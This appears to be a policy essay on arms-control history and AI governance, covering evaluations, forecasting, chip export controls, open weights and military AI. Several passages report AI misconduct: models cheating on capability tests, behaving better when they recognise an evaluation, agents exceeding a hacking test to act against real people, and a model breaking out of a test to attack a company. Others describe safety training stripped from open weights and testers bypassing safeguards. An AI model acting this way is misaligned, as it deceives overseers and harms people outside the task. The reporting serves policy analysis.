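Several scholars have studied the history of arms control to find what successful limits have in common. Sean Watts identified factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Crootof identified eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth drew on both to compare limits ranging from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. All three studies concluded that a weapon's military value matters most. Watts also found that weapons are harder to regulate once armies have built them into their operations, which supports the case for acting early.

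Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether states want an arms limit and whether it can work. States weigh a weapon's usefulness against its horror or the instability it would cause. To work, a limit needs a clear line, a way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few countries whose consent is essential. Armed forces must also be able to obey it in practice. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare broke down partly because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the rules required, gave up its main protection.

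These studies compare a small number of cases. Scholars judge how valuable a weapon was when they already know how its ban turned out, and the two judgements can affect each other. Blinding lasers may look useless today partly because the ban stopped armies from finding uses for them.

### The selection problem

A deeper difficulty is that states choose what to ban. If they agree to early bans only on weapons they do not much want, most early bans will hold, but that will be little evidence that a ban would hold for a weapon that generals value highly.

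A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose states banned 25 weapons early. Twenty had little military value, and 18 of those bans held. The other five had high military value, and only one of those bans held. A historian who counted all the bans together would find that 19 of 25, or 76 per cent, held, but the right forecast for a ban on a high-value weapon would be one in five, or 20 per cent.

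Some historical arms limits were very easy cases. The convention that bans blinding lasers also bans weapons that injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as splinters of glass. Scharre and Lamberth note that such splinters do not help an army win.

Bans can also fail when a weapon becomes more valuable. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were too inaccurate to be much use. By 1907 better aircraft were expected, and most major powers did not renew the ban. In 1911 an Italian pilot bombed Ottoman forces in Libya. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines lasted longer, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia left it so they could use mines to defend themselves.

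One way to test for selection is to compare states that were about equally willing to accept a limit, only some of which joined a treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried something close to this in a 2016 statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how favourable each state already was to such commitments and, after adjusting for that, found that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a treaty can make states show more restraint than they otherwise would. However, states signed this treaty more than twenty years after Hiroshima, so the study cannot settle how well early bans work.

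Biological weapons are also a partial exception. The American trials had shown that they could kill on a vast scale, but Nixon gave them up because a rival's having them would have hurt the United States more than having them helped it. A state can therefore lose little by giving up a very destructive weapon if it has a substitute and its rivals do not.

### What made early limits workable

| | Clear line | What the strongest states would give up | Way to check | Result |
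|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen bomb tests (proposed 1952)** | Yes: no explosion | A weapon far stronger than any they had | Detection from abroad | Washington never made the offer |
| **Biological weapons** | Partly: it depends on purpose | Little, for a nuclear power | None | Most states complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| **Blinding lasers** | Yes | Little | No inspections | Has held so far |
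| **Autonomous weapons** | No | Possibly a great deal | Very hard, since software can change | No binding limit |
| **Computer control of nuclear use** | Only at the extreme | Almost nothing | None | No known breach |

Whether states agreed to limit a weapon seems to have depended mostly on how much they would lose by giving it up. When they would lose little, they reached agreement without solving the problem of verifying compliance. Even a good way to verify compliance was not enough when they had more to lose, as with the hydrogen bomb. This pattern rests on only five cases, so it may not hold generally.

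Checking compliance mattered most when one side had a reason to cheat. The laser ban works without inspectors because few armies want to break it, whereas Soviet leaders evidently wanted biological weapons. Limits on tests are easier to check than limits on stockpiles, and this would have been true for both the hydrogen bomb and MIRV.

A narrow definition helps states agree and recognise a breach, but it is risky when a technology is new. In 1899 several governments also banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which arguably complied with the wording because a cylinder is not a projectile. The negotiators had defined the weapon by the delivery method they could foresee. The laser protocol avoids some of this risk because it refers to an injury, permanent blindness, which is the same whatever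 device causes it.

The gas ban also faced the problem of conjecture. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate in 1899, objected that nobody had yet developed gas shells, so nobody could show they were inhumane. Proof came in the First World War, when gas caused about a million casualties. In 1925 governments banned the use of gas in war, and in 1993 they agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether and admit inspectors. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

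Lena Trabucco, who studies the law of war at the University of Copenhagen, contrasts this strong regime with the weakly enforced rules on expanding bullets. She places AI weapons between the two, as too widespread to ban outright but too important to ignore, and warns against waiting for a catastrophe to create the political will to act. The early ban on gas failed to prevent a catastrophe, but it gave later negotiators a principle to build on when they agreed to a ban with inspectors 94 years later.

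## What governments can know about AI, and when

Governments banned gas shells in 1899 without having any to examine, whereas officials deciding about AI can use it themselves and hire people to test it. But these officials need to know what the models can do, what rivals have and what their own measures would achieve, and they are learning some of these things much faster than others.

### What the models can do

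Governments learned about the atomic bomb from their own laboratories, but they do not learn about frontier AI that way because private companies build it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that officials have to make an effort to understand the technology's current state, partly by letting the people who would use it experiment with it.

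In 2023 Britain set up a state body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), that studies frontier AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 of these systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report was the institute's first public overview and aimed to counter hype with evidence of what the systems can and cannot do.

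Evidence about what AI systems cannot do goes out of date quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If an official had correctly told a minister in the spring that AI could not do this kind of reasoning, that advice would have been wrong by November.

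Forecasts can become outdated even faster. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours and that the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

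Evidence that AI can do something stays useful much longer than evidence that it can't. If testers watch a model break into a well-defended network, that result will still matter next year, because later models will probably be able to do it too. When a model fails, testers learn only about that model at the time of the test. What AI can already do is therefore a more reliable basis for policy than what it cannot do yet.

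### Why a test score is hard to read

A failed test may not even show what the model could do at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, but 100 per cent when testers connected it to the test differently. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible when it can spend more computing power on thinking. A ministry that tests on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a rich adversary could do with the same model.

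Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating on its capability tests, and it treats its count of attempts as a minimum because its monitoring may miss some.

Officials also want to know how a model will behave when nobody is checking, and tests are worse at showing this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This matters mainly if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice checked this for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the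 task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it.

This work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern is general, a good result in a test the model can recognise is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Developers could do much more to settle the question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but giving little or no estimate of how that changes its behaviour.

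Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task during a hacking test and acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. During the pause, the British government had less new evidence about AI hacking, the capability that probably worried it most.

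### Forecasts more than twenty years apart

A government planning a submarine or a treaty needs to know what AI will be able to do in five or twenty years. Forecasters who have studied the question closely give very different answers.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The first is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

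The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different system, one on the commercial market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast date is the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

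| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Affordable AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Median 2047 |

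The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. If it does, the expert forecast gives a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065.

The definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. An AI that replaces researchers at one company could arrive years before a product that outperforms accountants, lawyers and architects at a reasonable price, and the panel might take further years to agree that such a product had arrived. But beating top experts at virtually everything is in most respects harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the AI Futures Project still gives it about an even chance of happening by some two decades before the panel's median date.

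Each group has made forecasting errors. The institute's panellists have underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 paper showing that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

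The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the project's best-known scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's dates also move a lot. One author's median for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) records little change in the group's dates in August. They shifted in November, mainly because of a single METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent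 of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's model, on its most aggressive settings, had given AI less than a 4 per cent chance of having such a large effect on the pace of progress. The new evidence may well be right, but a minister who had planned around the August dates would have had to start again in November.

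### What a government can do with the spread

Asking whether the disagreement would change the decision is more useful than averaging the forecasts, which would give a date in the 2030s that neither group believes in.

In the two-period model, preparing was the best choice when the probability of a real threat lay between 12.5 and 50 per cent. For simplicity, this comparison treats expert-level AI as the threat. The panel's experts put the chance of their milestone by 2039 at roughly 20 per cent (a quarter of 80 per cent), which falls in that range. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 falls partly in the range and partly above it, where acting at once is better. The two groups therefore disagree about whether to prepare or act, but waiting without preparing is not the best choice on either forecast.

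They also disagree about when to start. A government that trusted the panel could put off a preparation that takes two years, but not one that takes fifteen. Pruet and colleagues give an example of a slow preparation. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, navies would see a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines was first deployed. They argue that knowing the dates more precisely no longer matters much for deciding whether to act, because the debate has narrowed to between two years and ten, and both are short for security institutions.

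This is right about submarines, but the debate has not narrowed that far. The experts assign half of their probability to dates after 2050, and 24 years is long enough to design a new submarine or negotiate several treaties. The spread of forecast dates still matters a great deal for slow and expensive projects, but much less for measures that a government could take within a year and later cancel.

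### Counting a rival's AI

During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's silos and count its submarines in port. Missiles carrying multiple warheads (MIRVs) made this method less reliable, and AI weakens it further. Kissinger discussed the problem in *The Age of AI*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels writes that bases, ships and warheads could be located and counted, whereas networks serve both civilian and military purposes and can be used to launch untraceable attacks from anywhere. He expects governments to build up for the worst case when they can only guess at one another's strength.

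Analysts can't count AI models the way they count missiles, because a company can copy a model in minutes and the copy leaves no trace that a satellite could see. The same data centre may be used to answer customers' questions and design a weapon on the same day. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may be essentially unable to detect an important discovery made inside a small data centre.

The equipment is easier to observe. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers that keep sales records. Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Enough of this is public that the research group Epoch AI keeps open databases of data centres, chip sales and models. Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts also track how much AI output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how quickly it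 could redirect its computing power in an emergency.

When a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, American testers can download it and find out what it can do. The Soviet military never let Americans test its missiles this way. But the tests show only the minimum that the company is capable of, because it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Chip counts also have gaps. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that advanced Nvidia chips never approved for export to China were running in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, a company blacklisted by the United States. Even a perfect count would leave wide uncertainty about a rival's strength, which also depends on how efficiently its software uses the chips. Suppose analysts estimate that a rival has 100 units of chips, give or take 25, and think its software is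 between a third as efficient as their own and just as efficient. The rival's effective strength then lies between 25 and 125 units, a fivefold range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the software.

Overestimating a rival's AI capabilities and underestimating them are both dangerous. An intelligence service that treated every Chinese data centre as a military asset would repeat the mistake France made in 1936, when it counted Nazi party members in the Rhineland as troops. Pruet and colleagues note that fear of a rival's imminent advantage makes preventive war more attractive, and that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. Mitre points to the opposite danger, that China might get ahead without warning, and urges Washington to plan for it.

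### What measures would achieve

Graham Allison, who had drawn a general rule from Kissinger's example of Hitler, spent a week in 2024 discussing AI with former officials and company leaders. He concluded that nobody knew how likely the gravest risks were, such as AI helping people to make biological weapons, and that "no one knows what to do about them". In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he compares the situation with the first years of the nuclear age. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war and one of the most hard-headed statesmen of his time, advised Truman to share the American nuclear monopoly with Britain and Stalin's Soviet Union.

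Sixteen months later the position had not improved much. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, and none expressed confidence that they could predict AI's effects or that anyone knew the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, described leaders torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues observe that hypersonic missiles and lasers are also unpredictable, but that people don't seriously debate whether those weapons will let small groups undermine states, as they do about AI. They call the range of uncertainty about AI so large "as to be unhelpful". OpenAI has an interest in being the company governments consult about AI, but its interviewees, who included a former deputy defence secretary and two former deputy national security advisers, had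 less reason to exaggerate their ignorance.

One of Allison's two statements has held up better than the other. Since 2024, testers have learned a good deal about what models can do, which bears on how likely the risks are. They have learned less about remedies, except for safeguards inside a model, which people can test directly. AISI times how long its experts need to find a general way around these safeguards. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

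Nobody can run such a test on an export control, because the models it prevents are never built. Officials also don't know how much an advantage in chips matters. Pruet and colleagues say it is unresolved whether computing power will become decisive for national power at all, and whether a country with ten times as much would make discoveries decisively faster. The British report makes no policy recommendations, and test scores alone could not support many.

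### AI as a forecaster

If AI is improving so fast, it might supply the foresight that governments lack. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI superforecaster is usually a frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched elite human forecasters. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving machines with a human score from 2024.

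*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI programs in a forecasting contest by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. A foreign ministry can now get expert-level odds on an election or a ceasefire in minutes.

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks AI will not end strategic surprise. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he argues that an AI system lacks data on closed countries such as North Korea and can learn only from the past. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done such a thing before. Leaders with closed minds would ignore good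 warnings anyway, as Israel's head of military intelligence did before Egypt attacked in 1973. The future also depends partly on how rivals respond to a government's moves.

Some of these points apply just as well to human analysts, who made the mistake over Cuba. A program that learned from the same history need not do worse. A forecast can be worth having even though a leader may ignore it. Brenner accepts that gaining hours or days of warning is valuable, and he mainly objects to handing strategic decisions over to a machine, which few enthusiasts for AI forecasting propose. His point about rivals is much harder to answer, because an adversary with a similar system can predict what a government expects and do something else.

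Enthusiasts for AI forecasting also report a weakness on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if a government adopts some policy. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier. Experts think it has improved since then but is still behind the best people. A conditional forecast can also mislead. Countries that impose export controls may differ from those that do not, so a link between controls and slower rivals might not mean that the controls slowed anyone. To test whether AI can separate cause from coincidence, researchers have it forecast games of *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

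AI forecasters are also weak, as humans are, at predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. AI solved one in November. For now, AI forecasters help most with ordinary political events and least with the effects of AI policies and the pace of AI progress.

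### Which decisions governments know enough to make

Governments know far more about AI than they did in 2023, but they are still falling behind it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing during development, before the usual tests on a finished model. In one respect knowledge is shrinking, contrary to Kissinger's first premise that it grows as events unfold. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

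A government can make some decisions about AI before its understanding catches up with the technology. It already knows enough to require tests before a frontier model goes on sale. Testers have shown that models have dangerous abilities and that people can get past their safeguards, and those findings will remain valid. If the danger turns out to be smaller than it looks, the requirement will only have delayed some products by a few weeks. But the government does not know enough to certify that an open-weight model will stay harmless, because that judgment would rest on what the model failed to do during testing.

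An army can learn from trials whether a system finds the right targets, and that is enough to justify using it where a soldier can check and correct its results. Trials are a poor basis for using it where mistakes cannot be corrected, because an enemy will try to deceive the system and a model may behave differently outside a test.

The case for export controls is more mixed. Pruet and colleagues note that the first companies to reach important levels of capability have so far been those investing enormous amounts in computing. Chips are also one of the few parts of a rival's programme that officials can count. These facts support controls that a government can tighten or relax, but they do not show how strict the controls should be, and more years of controls may not show it either.

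Rival governments also know enough to negotiate. They could start with limits on things each side can observe, such as very large data centres, and leave aside software limits that nobody can check.

Before attacking a rival's data centres to stop its AI programme, a government would have to know that the rival was close to a decisive capability, that the decisive work was being done in those buildings, and that destroying them would stop the programme rather than start a war. No government has that knowledge about AI, and the Bush administration was wrong about all three points in Iraq.

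## Which government options on AI are narrowing

Governments are losing some of their options on AI quickly and others slowly, and in 2026 they gained a few. Kissinger's second premise, that the scope for action shrinks with time, therefore has to be assessed separately for each option.

### Chip exports

The United States limits China's supply of advanced AI chips by requiring sellers to obtain a licence, which officials can refuse. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly all of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced the first broad version in October 2022. Chinese policy makes the best commercial AI available to the military, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).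 The rule therefore applied to all of China, because Washington could not cut off the military without also cutting off companies.

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| **October 2023** | Extended the rule to chips that Nvidia had modified to stay within the limits | Tighter |
| **January 2025** | Issued a worldwide licensing system, which also covered some model weights | Tighter |
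| **May 2025** | Announced that it would not enforce that system | Looser |
| **January 2026** | Began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case | Looser |
| **November 2026** | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The legal power to control chips has not shrunk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest change, describes a long-term expansion of that power "in fits and starts". But a given rule now keeps less from China than it once did, because Chinese companies have found ways around the controls and Chinese chipmakers have improved.

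The first rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials had underestimated how far a developer could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, an inefficient but workable method. The controls were also supposed to keep Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor.

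Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, lobbied for months for the H200 sales, which tested an argument for loosening the controls. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, so Washington will have something to withhold later. Opponents reply that nobody can take back a chip after delivery.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China also depended on Beijing. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" H200s had reached China. Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing was about to allow limited purchases to ease a temporary shortage, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then, according to *H200 AI GPUs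 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese-made chips were already taking over the Chinese market.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The plan to keep China dependent on US chips probably came too late, since Beijing had already decided to limit that dependence.

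Substitution weakens a control even when nobody relaxes it. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power a year. They make 20 at home and smuggle in or rent another 10, so the controls withhold 70. If home production rises to 60, the same controls withhold only 30.

Chip smuggling is hard to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The largest suspected case since then involves Megaspeed, the blacklisted company linked to data centres in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation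 into diverted chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to restricted Nvidia chips this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

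The November 2026 rule targets this route. It requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is about the combined speed of 760 H200s. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule covers large training runs without restricting small customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

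Customs officers are less likely to notice rented chips than smuggled ones, but renting leaves a government with more control. A data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip in Shanghai will keep working for years. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, a government that wants to allow some Chinese access should prefer renting to selling, provided it can find out who the customers are. A customer that was cut off would still keep any model it had already trained.

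Chip controls will lose most of their force when Chinese factories can make enough good chips for Chinese developers. That had not happened by late 2026, when Beijing still had a shortage to ease. But the controls weaken as Chinese production improves, and using them gives China a reason to improve it faster.

### Releasing a model

An order to withhold or withdraw a model works only while its developer controls every copy. Once the developer publishes the weights, neither the developer nor its government can fix downloaded copies or cut off a dangerous user.

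Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some developers run a classifier, a second program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but users can undo that training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht reports that American officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its classifiers, and points out that this approach cannot work for open models.

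After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government still has a few weaker tools. It can refuse to buy services built on the model, press cloud companies not to host it and prosecute people who misuse it. The largest open-weight models also need several data-centre chips, so not everyone who downloads one can run it. This limit will weaken as engineers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Leicht expects today's most dangerous capabilities to reach consumer hardware eventually if nobody intervenes.

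Holding back a closed model therefore delays general access to its abilities for roughly as long as open-weight models trail the best closed models. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025, though it measured the gap differently each time. *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (Wright, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States leads China by seven months, which is relevant because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A gap on general tests may also be a poor guide to the gap in a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen.

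If the American lead is about seven months, a 30-day government review before each American release uses up about a seventh of it. The review may still be worthwhile, but it cannot do much about what happens when the lead runs out. The US government cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its model weights, and it would need Chinese cooperation or effective chip controls to delay that company's development of a dangerous model.

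### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system whose developers pride themselves on security, was 27 years old. AISI, the British testing institute, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

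Anthropic instead gave access to large technology companies and a few dozen other organisations that maintain important software. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model within 6 to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027.

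The range is wide, but even its later end leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. A bank or hospital may take months to install a finished repair, and some old equipment never gets one. In the two-period model, Glasswing is a preparation that raises e2, the share of the harm that a later response can avert. The increase depends on how many flaws the defenders fix before the lead runs out.

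The early end of the range now looks more accurate. Leicht describes how OpenAI's leading internal model, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack came only a few months after Anthropic's announcement. It suggests that more than one company had developed the ability, though a single attack doesn't prove that OpenAI's model matched Mythos Preview in every respect, and OpenAI had not released the model.

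Officials soon began deciding who could use such models. Leicht reports that the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 series temporarily. It also imposed sweeping export controls on Fable 5, which took that model off the market, and accepted its release only after long negotiations. According to Leicht, no statute gave officials general power over releases. Companies complied partly because they feared stricter measures and partly because their own models worried them.

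For now, an American government can influence who gets the most dangerous American models. It will lose much of the benefit when someone publishes an open-weight model with similar capabilities, because attackers will no longer need access to an American company's servers. It would then have to rely on defence, and the repairs companies had made in the meantime would still be useful.

### Military dependence on commercial AI

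The American armed forces now use commercial AI for work they could not easily do without it. The best-known case is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage. Palantir, a software company, built it into a much broader system. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, and helps staff choose targets. Anthropic's Claude was one of the models in the system.

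Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army can come to depend on such software without anyone choosing that outcome. Once it has moved the rest of its targeting staff to different jobs, switching the software off means losing most of its capacity to find targets until it trains replacements.

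The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported the following week that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Wright says the first day's target list, which Palantir's software processed, seems to have included an elementary school. This doesn't show whether the software, old data or a human decision caused the error, but the military was relying on such systems in a major war before peacetime tests could show how they would perform in one. In March the Pentagon moved to make Maven a permanent programme with stable long-term funding.

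The war began in the middle of a dispute over who sets the limits on such use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out from the court's opinion what followed:

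| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **24 February** | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term |
| **26 February** | Anthropic refuses |
| **3 March** | Hegseth determines that Claude presents a "significant supply chain risk" |
| **6 March** | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most |
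| **25 September** | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

Anthropic challenged a second designation, made under a different law, and a federal judge in San Francisco found it unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In the appeals court in Washington, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.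 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

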